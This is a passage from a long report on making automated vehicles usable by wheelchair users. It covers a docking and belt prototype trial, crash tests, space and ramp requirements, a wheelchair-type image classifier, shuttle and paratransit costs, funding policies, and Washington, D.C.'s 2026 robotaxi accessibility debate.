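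Another control lowers the seat belt. An arm near the driver's seat holds the belt out of the way while the passenger gets into position, then swings down and locks to the floor, laying the belt across the passenger's hips and chest. At the end of the trip, the passenger raises the arm, releases the hooks and drives back to the lift. The belt also has a manual release in case the powered one fails, but some passengers might need help to use it.

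### What happened when wheelchair users tried it

The 12 volunteers were regular wheelchair users aged 27 to 75. They watched a short video about the system, practiced in the test wheelchairs and then took a ride of 10 to 12 minutes near the laboratory. All 12 tried a power wheelchair and 11 also tried a manual one. The average times below do not include the lift.

| Step | Power wheelchair | Manual wheelchair |
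|---|---|---|
| Getting into position | Just over 2 minutes | 48 seconds |
| Docking | 12 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Putting on the belt | 50 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Taking off the belt | 36 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Undocking | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Leaving the space | Just over 1 minute | 26 seconds |

Docking was quick, and volunteers spent most of the time steering. In the power wheelchair, they moved forward to straighten up an average of five times. Only three of the 12 volunteers used a power wheelchair in daily life, so experienced users would probably be faster, but the test vehicle had no other passengers to steer around.

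Everyone docked successfully in every trial. Three of the 23 trials (13 percent) needed a small adjustment after the first attempt, compared with 28 percent in the laboratory study, which had eight volunteers. Klinich and colleagues think the camera view and the lights helped. Different people took part in the two studies, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

The belt was much less successful. It often rubbed against the volunteer's neck or caught on an armrest, and almost everyone had to guide it into place by hand. People with little arm movement, who most need an automatic belt, could not do that. In 8 of 31 measurements, which included some rides in volunteers' own wheelchairs or in vehicle seats, the lap belt was too high. A belt over the abdomen instead of the hips can let the passenger slide under it in a crash.

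The belt generally fit heavier people less well. The heaviest volunteer could not get it under the armrests of the power wheelchair and was unable to try the manual wheelchair. Posture also affected fit. One man with a spinal cord injury had a curved spine, which left the belt too high on his abdomen.

In the laboratory, the spring that takes up slack had been too weak to pull the belt snug, so the team used two in the van. These pulled the belt too tight while it was still coming down. A motor that tightens the belt only once it is in place might solve this, and the team's air bag supplier already made one.

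When asked whether they would recommend each device to a friend, volunteers gave the docking system an average of 7.9 out of 10 and the belt 7.6. These are good scores for a prototype, but the trial left out the people who most need one. Volunteers had to move from their own wheelchairs into the test ones, so someone like Brickl, who cannot move to a car seat, would probably not have qualified. Seven of the 12 volunteers chose an ordinary vehicle seat for the ride to the laboratory.

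### The crash tests

In the laboratory project, the first power wheelchair the team crash-tested broke loose. Two bolts in its docking attachment sheared, and the chair moved forward about 600 mm, three times the limit. The team fitted stronger bolts and replaced many of the aluminum parts with steel. The chair then passed, moving 107 mm.

Klinich and colleagues used these tests to give wheelchair makers a rule for choosing bolts: multiply the chair's mass by the deceleration, double the result for safety, and divide by the four bolts. For Brickl's chair at 20 g, this gives 3,880 pounds per bolt. The rule may be too lenient. For the 317.5-pound chair that broke loose, it gives about 3,175 pounds per bolt, but the bolts that sheared were rated at 4,422 pounds. The rule divides the load equally among the four bolts, but only the top two broke, which suggests that they carried more of it.

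After the van trial, the team tested both of its wheelchairs in a simulated frontal crash, and both met all the requirements that applied. Each moved forward 32 mm, against a limit of 200 mm. The power wheelchair was a Permobil F3 Corpus, which weighs 386 pounds with batteries, according to Permobil's *F3 Corpus*. The result is good evidence that the docking system can hold a chair as heavy as Brickl's, although it comes from a single test.

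The results are less informative about the safety of the person in the chair. The dummy had the build of an average man, while the volunteers with the worst belt fit were mostly heavier than average or had an unusual posture. A fairer test would place the belt on the dummy where it sat on those volunteers.

Side crashes are harder to protect against. In computer simulations of impacts on the side farther from the passenger, no belt arrangement kept the passenger in the wheelchair. The team designed an experimental air bag that hangs from the middle of the roof, and it helped keep the dummy in place in laboratory tests. The docking attachments also held, but the manual wheelchair's frame came partly apart. Wheelchairs sold as crash-tested have usually been tested only for frontal crashes.

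When the competition project ended in 2022, the team still wanted to improve the belt and test it with people using their own wheelchairs. The team also suggested adding voice controls and sounds for blind wheelchair users, who could not use the screens and lights. The last step would be a trial in an automated shuttle.

### How much room a wheelchair needs

A docking system is useful only if the passenger can reach it. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Golbabaei and colleagues' review of 57 studies on what an accessible automated vehicle needs. The review recommends ramps no steeper than 1:8, floor space for power wheelchairs of up to 870 by 1,508 mm, and securement that passengers can use without help.

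A ramp with a slope of 1:8 rises 1 unit for every 8 units of ground it covers. If it rises by *h*, its length is *h* × √(1² + 8²), or about 8.06*h*. If a vehicle's floor is 350 mm above the road, the ramp has to be 2.8 meters (9.3 feet) long. From a curb 150 mm high, the ramp rises only 200 mm and can be 1.6 meters (5.3 feet) long.

The passenger also needs room to line up with the ramp. A 1.5-meter wheelchair and a 1.6-meter ramp together take up more than three meters of sidewalk, and many sidewalks are narrower. A shorter, steeper ramp would fit more streets, but more passengers would need someone to push them. A lift avoids the slope, though its platform still has to be large enough for the chair.

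The Americans with Disabilities Act requires the wheelchair space inside a vehicle to be at least 30 by 48 inches (about 760 by 1,220 mm), a size based on common wheelchairs of the 1970s. The space in the review is about 40 percent larger in area than this minimum. A study that measured 495 people in their wheelchairs and scooters found that a space had to be 838 by 1,422 mm to fit 95 percent of the devices. A company can therefore meet the legal minimum with a space that is too small for some of its passengers.

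Passengers also need room to turn. In the Ann Arbor laboratory, Klinich and colleagues recorded how far forward volunteers moved while backing into place. The volunteers stayed within 48 inches in fewer than a tenth of trials and used the full 60 inches available in about three-quarters.

Wheelchair space is hard to add to an existing vehicle. *Accessibility in Transit Bus Automation* (Berg, Cregger and Machek, 2022) describes an attempt to fit a ramp and wheelchair securement to an existing low-speed shuttle. The finished vehicle had no room for power wheelchairs or scooters and still needed an attendant. The researchers who did the work thought they might have succeeded if the shuttle had been designed for access from the start.

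### Why docking depends on wheelchair makers

A company that runs automated shuttles can put docking hooks in all of its vehicles, but the hooks need tubes on passengers' wheelchairs, which the company cannot add. Voluntary US standards have included measurements for the tubes since 2009, but by 2022 no manufacturer had used them in a commercial product. Wheelchair makers and vehicle operators each have little reason to add their half of the system while the other half is missing.

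A voluntary standard for crash-tested wheelchairs has existed since 1999, but Klinich and colleagues report that most wheelchairs sold do not meet it. Many manufacturers worry that advertising a chair as safe for travel will expose them to lawsuits, although lawyers have told them that ignoring an obvious use of their product is also a risk.

Insurance is another obstacle. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people and some disabled people, covers a wheelchair only to the extent that the person needs it at home, and private insurers usually do the same. The crash-tested option typically adds $200 to $400 to the price of a chair that costs $2,000 to more than $15,000. Insurers often refuse to pay even this, because car journeys happen outside the home. People usually replace their wheelchairs about every five years, and no manufacturer would add the crash-tested hardware to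 a chair after it was sold, so even if every new wheelchair came with docking tubes, many passengers would wait years for one.

Adding tubes to existing chairs would be faster, but the Ann Arbor team designed attachments for only five wheelchair models in four years. Covering the hundreds of models in use would require the manufacturers' help. Some manual wheelchair users would also object to the extra weight, which they would have to push all day.

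If only some wheelchairs can dock, this would probably exclude people with older chairs, people whose insurers refuse to pay, and visitors using borrowed chairs. It may also exclude people with highly customized seats, because an attachment that passed its crash test on a standard model may not suit theirs. Docking would not be enough for the heaviest passengers. Mobility Management calculates that the belts used in the US standard can hold a person of up to 450 pounds at 20 g, and says no test exists for anyone heavier.

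The four straps fit most wheelchairs, but somebody has to fasten them. If a transit agency removed its attendants because docking worked for half of its wheelchair users, the other half would lose a service they can use now. The Ann Arbor van avoided this problem by keeping anchors for straps beside the docking hooks. A fleet could do the same and send an attendant when a passenger needs one, but that passenger might wait longer than everyone else.

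### Recognizing the wheelchair

A vehicle without staff also has to identify the type of wheelchair about to board, because a power wheelchair needs more room and a stronger attachment than a manual one. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether software could distinguish the two types in a photograph. This is a different problem from detecting a wheelchair user in traffic.

The models were trained on 4,362 images. The researchers collected another 467 photographs, using 273 to choose the best version of each model and 194 for the final test. The best model was right 92.1 percent of the time. It recognized 94.8 percent of the manual wheelchairs but only 83.7 percent of the powered ones, mistaking about one powered wheelchair in six for a manual one.

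The overall score overstates the models' performance because 147 of the 194 test photographs showed manual wheelchairs. A program that labeled every photograph "manual" would have scored 75.8 percent. The weakest of the four models scored 75.6 percent, although it recognized some of the power wheelchairs.

The best model's accuracy rose to 98 percent when it classified only the 70 percent of photographs where its confidence was highest. Under the strongest blur, which might resemble images from a camera with a wet or dirty lens, its score on a combined measure that gives both types of wheelchair equal weight fell from 0.89 to 0.60.

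Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the software to bring up the right boarding checklist or ask a person to confirm the type of wheelchair, but not to move a ramp or start docking by itself. A wrong answer could start a boarding procedure that does not suit the chair. Even when the answer is correct, a photograph cannot confirm the chair's weight or whether its docking tubes are sound, which matter most for safety.

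Asking the passenger would often be simpler. A booking app could store the make, model and size of someone's wheelchair, which would give the vehicle more information than the label "powered". A camera could still catch mistakes, such as when a passenger arrives in a borrowed chair.

### Automated services in 2026

No automated passenger service appears to carry people seated in their wheelchairs without an attendant on board. Waymo's and Zoox's robotaxis do not take passengers who stay in their wheelchairs, and goMARTI takes them only with an operator on board. A 2022 survey by Berg and colleagues found that accessible automated buses in the United States were still prototypes and relied heavily on attendants.

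Ahmed and colleagues report that no standard yet provides for securement that every wheelchair user can operate alone. They also mention a current competition, run by General Motors and the engineering association SAE, in which university teams adapt a vehicle so that a wheelchair user can enter it and be secured.

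## What an accessible automated shuttle costs, and who pays

A vehicle with a docking system like the Ann Arbor prototype still needs a ramp or lift and enough floor space for a power wheelchair to turn. In a small automated shuttle, these features seem to cost little compared with the wages of the staff member on board.

### One shuttle in three versions

In 2019, Western Michigan University began a project to carry disabled students around its campus in two automated shuttles, four-seat electric pods from the British company Aurrigo. As built, the pods had no ramp, no way to secure a wheelchair and too little floor space for one. Engineers moved the axles apart to lengthen the cabin, then added a ramp that slides out by hand, folding seats and four straps to hold a wheelchair in place.

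Rojas, Tabattanon and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle Performance Analysis of a Wheelchair Accessible Autonomous Electric Shuttle*, compared this retrofit with the standard pod and with a purpose-built version that exists only as a computer model. They simulated each shuttle going over a 5 cm bump and making a U-turn. To estimate range, they recorded the speed of a car driven around the campus route, then simulated each shuttle repeating those speeds until its battery fell to 5 percent. They modeled costs separately, over 15 years of service.

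| | Standard | Retrofit | Purpose-built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 8.0 kWh | 4.8 kWh | 8.4 kWh |
| Range | 37 miles | 22 miles | 32 miles |
| Turning radius | 3.5 m | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |
| Wheelchairs that fit the floor space | None | 36% | 95% |
| Ramp capacity | No ramp | 450 lb | 600 lb |
| Assumed price | $85,000 | $105,000 | $95,000 |
| Average cost per passenger | $1.19 | $1.22 | $1.21 |

In their abstract, Rojas and colleagues report that the retrofit cut the range by 38 percent, while the purpose-built design "makes no compromises in vehicle dynamics or driving range". But their detailed results show that the purpose-built shuttle lost five miles of range, needed the most room to turn and cost two cents more per passenger than the standard one. Ahmed and colleagues still repeated the abstract's claim in 2026.

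The five-mile loss of range may be an overestimate. Dividing the paper's figure for each shuttle's usable battery energy by its figure for energy use per mile gives about 38 miles for the standard shuttle, 22 for the retrofit and 37 for the purpose-built one. Only the purpose-built shuttle's result differs much from its simulated range, and the paper does not explain why.

### Why batteries in the floor get in the way

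Builders of accessible vans usually lower the floor, but in most electric cars a flat battery pack fills the space below it. Anyone converting one would have to either shrink or move the pack, along with its wiring, cooling and crash protection, or leave the floor where it is and fit a longer ramp.

The campus shuttle's floor was already low, at 255 mm, so the engineers needed to lengthen the cabin but not lower the floor. *Vehicle Performance Analysis of an Autonomous Electric Shuttle Modified for Wheelchair Accessibility*, a master's thesis by Rojas (2020), explains that they had to take some of the room from the batteries. The new battery pack stored 40 percent less energy. This accounts for nearly all of the lost range, because the heavier shuttle used only 6 percent more energy per mile.

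The purpose-built version kept most of its range because the researchers gave it six of the new batteries instead of four and assumed they would fit. A designer starting from scratch might well find the space, perhaps under the seats, but the simulation doesn't show that.

### What drives the cost result

The cost advantage of the purpose-built shuttle is also an assumption. In his thesis, Rojas estimated that a retrofit would add $20,000 to the price and that building in the same features would add $5,000 to $10,000. The cost model used $10,000 for the built-in features. With those inputs, the purpose-built shuttle was almost certain to be cheaper.

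The gap is only a cent because an on-board operator dominates the budget. The operator's pay starts at $55,000 a year and rises 5 percent annually, which adds up to nearly $1.2 million over 15 years. Without an operator, the price of the vehicle would matter much more. The retrofit raises that price by 24 percent, compared with 12 percent for the purpose-built design.

The cost per passenger is low because the model assumes 300 passengers a day in five hours of service, or 60 an hour. Even with all four seats full, the shuttle would have to finish a trip and load again every four minutes. At goMARTI's 1.3 passengers per service hour, the same daily budget would be about $55 per passenger in the standard shuttle and $56 in either accessible one.

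Some of the model's other inputs are also generous. In the model, the retrofitted shuttle covers 9,400 miles a year, which takes more than a full charge every day, but there is no cost for time spent charging. The assumed 15-year lifespan is long for a vehicle full of sensors and computers. Larger automated shuttles, which hold 12 to 15 people, cost $225,000 to $250,000 each, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation summary of research on 120 deployments.

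Cost per passenger also leaves out the main difference between the two accessible designs, which is whom they can carry. The retrofit takes only manual wheelchairs. Its ramp holds 450 pounds, so Kelsey Brickl's 388-pound power wheelchair would leave 62 pounds for Brickl herself. The purpose-built shuttle's ramp holds 600 pounds, which would leave 212. A shuttle that fits 95 percent of wheelchairs instead of 36 percent would be good value even if it cost a few cents more per passenger. Both designs use straps, so somebody still has to fasten them.

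### What paratransit costs now

An accessible shuttle might partly replace paratransit. National cost figures cover "demand response", which combines paratransit with other booked services, some open to everyone. According to APTA's *2025 Public Transportation Fact Book* (2025), a trade association's digest based largely on federal data, these services cost $7.37 billion in 2023 and provided 158.7 million trips. That is about $46 a trip, compared with $8.45 on an ordinary bus. Demand-response fares brought in $3.37 a trip, or 7 percent of the cost. The Federal Transit Administration has since released data for 2025 through *The National Transit Database (NTD)*.

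Paratransit was already expensive before the recent rise in wages. The average trip cost $29.30 in 2010, and GAO (2015), the audit agency of the US Congress, put the average fare at $2. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits how much agencies can charge.

The share of demand-response costs that goes to labour is harder to determine. Agencies spend 30 percent on wages and benefits for their own staff. Another 51 percent goes to contractors, and the national figures do not show how much of that the contractors spend on staff. Wages and benefits make up 61 percent of the costs that are not contracted out, so the true share for labour is at least 30 percent and may be closer to 60. It includes mechanics and office staff, whom automated driving would not replace.

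### Labour cost per ride

A simple example shows how much staffing affects cost. Suppose each vehicle carries 1.3 riders per service hour, as goMARTI's did, and every employee costs $40 an hour. The $40 figure and the staffing levels below are assumptions.

| Staffing | Labour per vehicle-hour | Labour per ride |
|---|---|---|
| An operator in every vehicle | $40 | $31 |
| One remote supervisor for ten vehicles | $4 | $3 |
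| An attendant in every vehicle | $40 | $31 |
| Remote supervision, plus an attendant in one vehicle in ten | $8 | $6 |

Replacing operators with remote supervisors saves about $28 a ride. Putting an attendant in every vehicle to fasten wheelchairs eliminates that saving, and if the company also keeps the remote supervisors, labour costs $34 a ride, more than before automation. Attendants might earn less than drivers, but they would have to earn much less to change this result.

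The last row shows why a company would rather put its attendants in only a few vehicles. This would save money, but wheelchair users would wait longer because fewer vehicles could take them. A docking system that passengers can use alone would avoid this trade-off, so it could be worth far more to an operator than the hardware costs.

Carrying more people also lowers the cost per ride. *MARTA Reach* (2023), a study of an on-demand shuttle pilot with human drivers in Atlanta, estimates that each vehicle cost $50 to $70 an hour to run. In a simulation, the cost per rider was $18 to $35 at twice the pilot's ridership and $12 to $24 at three times. A busy staffed shuttle can therefore cost less per ride than an unstaffed one with few riders, though filling it usually means more detours or longer waits.

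### Why a company may leave wheelchair users out

A company compares what a ride costs with the fare it receives. Much of the benefit of carrying a wheelchair user goes to other people, such as the transit agency that no longer has to provide the trip, the employer who can fill a job, and the relative who has a free afternoon. The company may therefore turn down a ride that is worth more to society than it costs.

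Suppose a robotaxi company could carry a wheelchair user for $35 and charge the ordinary fare of $15. Otherwise the passenger would take paratransit, at the national average cost of $46 and a fare of $3. If the passenger switches:

- the transit agency saves $43;
- the company loses $20;
- the passenger pays $12 more but no longer has to book a day ahead.

Together they are $11 better off, even before counting the convenience, but the company will not offer the ride. It could cover its loss with a higher fare for wheelchair users, but that would be unfair and often illegal. The example assumes that the agency saves the full average cost. But the paratransit van may still run for other passengers, so the agency might save much less.

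Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that pays for ramps and attendants when its rivals do not has to charge more or earn less. Some Californian advocates hope that disabled customers will be profitable. This is more plausible for blind passengers, who can use the existing cars, than for people who need a different vehicle and someone to secure their wheelchair.

### A fee on each trip

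California charges ride-hailing companies 10 cents a trip to fund wheelchair-accessible service. In July 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026) approved $15.4 million from the program for 2026–27. Seventeen local administrators will pass the money to transport providers in 21 counties. Companies can deduct their own spending on accessible rides from what they owe if they meet standards for waiting times and completed trips. The program would have ended in January 2026, but the legislature extended it to 2032, according to CPUC's *Decision Closing Proceeding* (2026).

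The 10-cent fee is small compared with the cost of an accessible trip. If a trip costs $46, as in paratransit, the fees from 460 ordinary trips pay for one. At that cost, the $15.4 million would pay for about 330,000 trips across the 21 counties. Extending the fee to Waymo's robotaxis would raise about $1.5 million a year at the company's late-2025 rate of trips in California.

A fee could be enough if it only had to cover a company's loss on each accessible ride. If that loss were $20, as in the example above, and wheelchair users took 1 percent of rides, the fee on each of the other rides would have to be about 20 cents. At 7 percent, roughly the proportion of wheelchair-accessible rides at goMARTI, it would be $1.50. Other passengers would probably pay most of this through higher fares, though a company competing with cheap alternatives might have to absorb some of it.

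The main advantage of a fee is that the money can go to whichever provider has suitable vans now. But a fee does not require any robotaxi to have a ramp, so wheelchair users may permanently have to use a separate service.

### A required share, or every vehicle

A quota requires a company to make some of its vehicles accessible, such as the 10 percent that San Diego's accessibility board wants. A fleet of 1,000 automated vehicles that each give 20 rides a day would provide 36.5 million rides over five years. Retrofitting 100 of them at $20,000 each, the price Rojas assumed, would cost $2 million, or 5 cents for each ride the fleet gives. A mandate to build access into every vehicle, at $10,000 each, would cost $10 million, or 27 cents a ride. Rojas's prices were for a tiny campus shuttle, so a robotaxi could cost considerably more to adapt.

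Staff would cost far more than the hardware. Attendants in the 100 accessible vehicles, at $40 an hour for 16 hours a day, would cost $117 million over the five years, or $3.20 a ride if spread over every ride. A company could send attendants only when passengers request them, but the service would be slower, though cheaper.

Under either rule, the company pays first and probably passes much of the cost on to its passengers. With a quota, wheelchair users also wait longer. If accessible vehicles cost more to run, a company may have a reason to keep them parked, so a quota works better with a limit on waiting times.

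A mandate on every vehicle removes that difference in waiting and stops companies from undercutting rivals by leaving out the ramp. It also gives manufacturers a large enough market to justify a new design. City buses offer an encouraging precedent: after federal law required new ones to be accessible, the accessible share of the US fleet reached 93 percent in 2003 and 99.9 percent in 2023, according to APTA. But most buses have a driver to help, and a fully accessible fleet of driverless cars would still exclude people who cannot secure their own wheelchairs.

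An accessibility mandate that takes effect before a suitable vehicle exists also deprives blind people and others of inaccessible cars they could have used in the meantime. Washington, D.C., has faced this problem with a proposed deadline for accessible robotaxis.

### Public purchase

A transit agency can also buy accessible automated shuttles or pay a private company for rides. In the example of the $35 ride, any payment between $20 and $43 would leave both the agency and the company better off. Taxpayers bear this cost, as they do for most public transport. The Federal Transit Administration's *National Transit Summaries and Trends* (2024) reports that fares supplied only 10.8 percent of US transit funding in 2023.

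Public money comes with accessibility duties. Under paratransit guidelines from Hernando County, Florida, reviewers use a checklist to see whether private companies that run on-demand services for the agency, including services with automated vehicles, have only accessible vehicles or can document equivalent service. An agency therefore must still meet its own accessibility obligations when it hires a company whose cars have no ramps.

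Agencies may still be tempted to buy inaccessible rides for the passengers who can use them. An older article in METRO Magazine reports that contracted paratransit trips cost $40 to $60, while ride-hailing could provide the same trips for less than $20. It also reports that more than 80 percent of paratransit riders can walk. Boston was among the first cities to offer such riders Uber and Lyft. Robotaxis could make these trips even cheaper. The savings could pay for better service for wheelchair users, but if the agency spends them elsewhere, those users will be left with a smaller van service that costs more per trip and is therefore vulnerable to cuts.

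### What better access might be worth

The best-known estimates of the benefits are about a decade old. Claypool, Bin-Nun and Gerlach argued in 2017 that removing transport barriers could open job opportunities to about two million disabled Americans, and estimated that it would save $19 billion a year in health spending connected with missed medical appointments. Rojas cited the $19 billion in his thesis as the loss from a lack of transport among about six million people with mobility difficulties. That is more than $3,000 per person per year, and the total is over two and a half times US spending on demand-response service in 2023.

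These numbers describe a problem that automated vehicles might help solve, but no one has measured the benefit. People miss appointments for many reasons besides transport, and a ride to work does not help someone whom employers refuse to hire.

Harper and colleagues estimated in 2016 that vehicle miles in the United States would rise by up to 14 percent if people who do not drive, older people and people with medical conditions that restrict travel used cars as much as comparable people without those limits. This is an upper bound, because some people stay home for reasons other than lacking a car. The extra miles would add to traffic, but it would be odd to ask disabled people in particular to stay home to reduce it.

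### Fares and lost transit riders

*The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) models automated on-demand shuttles in two parts of Atlanta. If passengers paid the same share of the cost as they do now, fares would range from $3.87 to $9.22 in Belvedere and from $3.11 to $6.24 in West Atlanta, based on hypothetical hourly costs. The highest Belvedere fare is nearly three times the average demand-response fare, and many disabled people have low incomes.

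Fares also affect whether automated services feed public transport or compete with it. METRO Magazine reports that a modeling study of trips to transit stops in the San Francisco Bay Area found that automated services might increase transit ridership, especially if they cost less than about $6. A robotaxi that takes someone the whole way could have the opposite effect. In its report on 2023, FTA attributes a fall in transit ridership largely to ride-hailing, but it states this as a belief and offers no analysis.

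If robotaxis took a tenth of all US bus trips, transit agencies would lose about $315 million a year in fares, based on the 2023 average of 95 cents a trip. That is 1.1 percent of what the buses cost to run. The larger risk is that politicians will cut routes because fewer people ride the buses. Almost every bus can carry a wheelchair user. If the robotaxis that replace bus trips cannot, those cuts would most hurt wheelchair users who have no other way to travel.

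## Washington, D.C.: whether robotaxis must wait until wheelchair users can ride

In 2026 the D.C. Council considered allowing robotaxis that blind people could use but power-wheelchair users could not. Its transportation committee rejected the robotaxi bill in November. A separate bill on taxis and ride-hailing, which its sponsor wrote to cover robotaxis too, had passed its first vote by early December. For now, companies may only test automated vehicles in the city, and a person must be on board to take over.

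### The May bill

Charles Allen, the committee's chair, introduced the robotaxi bill, B26-0684, with two colleagues on May 1. He wrote in a covering letter that automated vehicles "can better accommodate people with disabilities". But the bill, the Council of the District of Columbia's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), had only one requirement specifically for disabled passengers. Companies had to offer a website or app that let these passengers "request and receive transportation services".

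Wheelchair users could have argued that the word "receive" required accessible cars, since nobody receives a ride in a car they cannot enter. But the clause was about the booking interface, and a company could probably have satisfied it by listing a human-driven van in its app. Robotaxi companies also had to follow the city's existing laws on taxis and ride-hailing. Those laws require large taxi companies, but not ride-hailing companies, to have accessible cars, and the bill did not specify which rule would apply to robotaxis.

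The bill would have required companies to explain how they would move their cars around so that people in some of the city's eight wards did not wait much longer than people in others. It would not have required a similar plan to prevent much longer waits for wheelchair users. The companies' quarterly reports would have covered miles, trips, breakdowns and crashes, but not accessible rides.

### The July hearing

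More than 80 people and organizations testified at a ten-hour hearing on July 13 (Greg Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). Most of the argument was about issues other than wheelchair access. Companies and business groups wanted lower fees and no limit on fleets, while unions and drivers warned of crashes and lost jobs (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026, *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*).

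Disabled residents disagreed about how soon to let the cars in. In NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*, Claire Stanley, the American Council of the Blind advocate whom ride-hailing drivers have refused because of her guide dog, described the freedom she feels in an automated car as an adult who has never been able to drive. Kelly Mack, who uses a wheelchair, told NOTUS that most of the accessible Uber and Lyft rides she orders cancel on her. She and her husband once had to go to the airport the day before an early flight because paratransit could not guarantee her an accessible vehicle. At the hearing, she asked the council to legally require Waymo to provide access. Otherwise, she said, it would be "putting the onus on my community to litigate".

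The two groups' positions were close, and they disagreed mainly about timing. Heidi Case, another wheelchair user, told NOTUS that she supported other disabled people getting what they needed and wanted the bill to cover more disabled people. In written testimony two weeks after the hearing, the American Foundation for the Blind urged the council to encourage robotaxis and also to require access for wheelchair users. It suggested that companies provide a growing number of accessible vehicles and eventually accessible automated ones. No company sells rides in a robotaxi that takes an occupied wheelchair, so an access requirement that applied from the first day would have kept all robotaxis out.

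Waymo repeated that it had found no suitable electric vehicle to buy. A Tesla spokesperson testified that the company was trying to develop a "purpose-built wheelchair-accessible autonomous vehicle", a plan PCWPlus also reported that month. Tesla's plan makes it harder to argue that the industry cannot build such a car, but the company has given no launch date. It also has not explained how a passenger traveling alone would secure the wheelchair and fasten a seat belt, so the car might still need an attendant.

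Accessible automated vans with an attendant are already available, so wheelchair users would not have to wait for new technology if a company were willing to pay for staff. The city's Accessibility Advisory Committee put May Mobility's vans, like those in Grand Rapids, on its June 2025 agenda (Department of For-Hire Vehicles, *Accessibility Advisory Committee (AAC) Meeting*, 2025).

### What happened when ride-hailing arrived

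Both sides can draw lessons from the arrival of Uber and Lyft. D.C. law, as published by Justia, required taxi companies with 20 or more cabs to make at least 6 percent of them wheelchair-accessible by the end of 2014. The required share is now 20 percent. The city let in Uber and Lyft over a decade ago with no such rule, which Jonathan Rogers, director of the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles, calls a "big flaw". By early 2026 taxis had only 5 percent of the market, according to the department's *2026 Performance Oversight Pre-hearing Questions* (2026), and the accessibility quota did not apply to the other 95 percent.

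Wheelchair users conclude that the city should set its conditions before robotaxi companies grow large. But the taxi quota suggests that such conditions may go unenforced. NBC Washington found no sign that the city had ever enforced the quota, and the city agency's director told the station, "We can't punish them into compliance." Through a public records request, The Wash found that only two of the 18 taxi companies large enough to be covered by the quota were meeting it.

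Taxi companies do have an excuse, since about three-quarters of the city's taxi market consists of drivers who own their cabs, many of whom struggle to make a living. A robotaxi company chooses its whole fleet and has far more money, so the city could enforce a quota against it more easily.

Advocates also say that accessible taxi service in D.C. declined as ride-hailing grew, and the National Council on Disability reports the same trend nationwide. D.C.'s published figures start too late to test the local claim. The Department of For-Hire Vehicles' *Accessibility Advisory Committee (AAC) Meeting* (2026) and the previous year's presentation compare figures for March in three different years, all long after Uber and Lyft arrived.

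| | March 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible taxis on the road | 71 | 72 | 80 |
| Accessible taxis that carried wheelchair users | 63 | 52 | 53 |
| Trips by accessible taxis, with any passenger | Not given | 12,992 | 16,989 |
| Trips for which someone requested an accessible taxi | 1,969 | 1,890 | 1,841 |

Over these two years, the number of accessible taxis rose by nine while trips for wheelchair users fell by 6 percent, a slight decline in a small service. Evidence of a collapse would have to come from figures for the 2010s, when the quota was increasing the number of accessible taxis while ride-hailing was drawing drivers away.

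### The 166,000 accessible rides

NOTUS gave a much larger number in its coverage of the hearing. It reported that D.C. taxis completed more than 166,000 "wheelchair-accessible rides" in 2025 and, according to Jonathan Rogers, provide about 96 percent of such rides in the city. That is about 13,800 rides a month, which is close to the number of trips that accessible taxis make with all passengers, whether or not they use a wheelchair. Under the department's definitions, a trip by an accessible taxi counts even if the passenger hailed it on the street and walked to the door.

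If the March 2025 rate held all year, wheelchair users took about 22,700 taxi trips that year, or around one-seventh of the 166,000. The 96 percent may be too high for the same reason. It may compare all 166,000 taxi trips with the ride-hailing trips that people booked because they needed a ramp. In that case, there were about 6,900 such ride-hailing trips, and taxis' share of trips by wheelchair users was closer to 77 percent.

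Even the smaller count leaves out people who failed to get a taxi. The department gives 1,841 as both the number of accessible trips that people requested in March 2026 and the number that wheelchair users took. Those can be equal only if every request succeeded, but passengers say some requests fail. Naomi Hess told NBC Washington that she had called the city's accessible-taxi hotline several times and that it couldn't find her a ride.

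More than half of wheelchair users' taxi trips go through Transport DC, a program the city subsidizes. Outside that program, the department counted 917 trips by wheelchair users in March 2026. Only 50 of them, fewer than two a night across the whole city, were between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. Perhaps few wheelchair users want to go out at night, but they may also have stopped trying because taxis were too hard to get.

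The city has been paying to keep accessible taxis in service, with modest results. In one pilot it spent $255,000 on 435 trips, or $586 each. The next pilot, in 2025, cost about $149,000 including administration. The Department of For-Hire Vehicles credits it with 558 additional trips, or $267 each, and with cutting the average wait from 24 minutes to under 20. One taxi company recruited four new drivers, but only one drove enough to earn the $1,000 bonus. In a separate program, the department paid for repairs that put 32 accessible taxis back on the road.

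### The November revision and its defeat

Allen's revised bill, dated November 9, had a deadline for accessible robotaxis and a firm limit on the number of cars. The table compares the main terms, and those for the revision come from Greg Rogers's summary.

| | May bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet limit | 200 vehicles per operator until the city approves an expansion plan | 200 per operator and 800 citywide |
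| Paid rides | From January 1, 2028 | Unlikely before 2028 |
| Testing before applying | 180 days and 250,000 miles | 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles |
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per vehicle |
| Charge per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Wheelchair-accessible automated vehicles | No requirement | First ones by January 1, 2032, or earlier if available elsewhere; 20 percent of each fleet by 2034 |
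| Share of net revenue for disabled people's transport | None | A quarter for three years, then half |

The deadline could become earlier but not later. Once the Department of For-Hire Vehicles certified that an accessible automated vehicle had entered commercial service elsewhere in the United States, companies in D.C. would have 18 months to start adding such vehicles. For example, if the department certified in July 2028 that Tesla's vehicle had entered service in Texas, the duty in D.C. would begin in January 2030. The free, staffed vans in Grand Rapids probably would not count as commercial service, though a lawyer could argue that they do.

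With 800 robotaxis in the city, the 20 percent requirement would have meant 160 wheelchair-accessible ones, twice the number of accessible taxis on the road in March 2026. Greg Rogers estimates that a third or more of a robotaxi fleet is off the road at any time for charging, cleaning and repairs, which would leave about 107 accessible robotaxis in service at most. But wheelchair users might have had to wait for them until 2034, up to six years after everyone else could ride.

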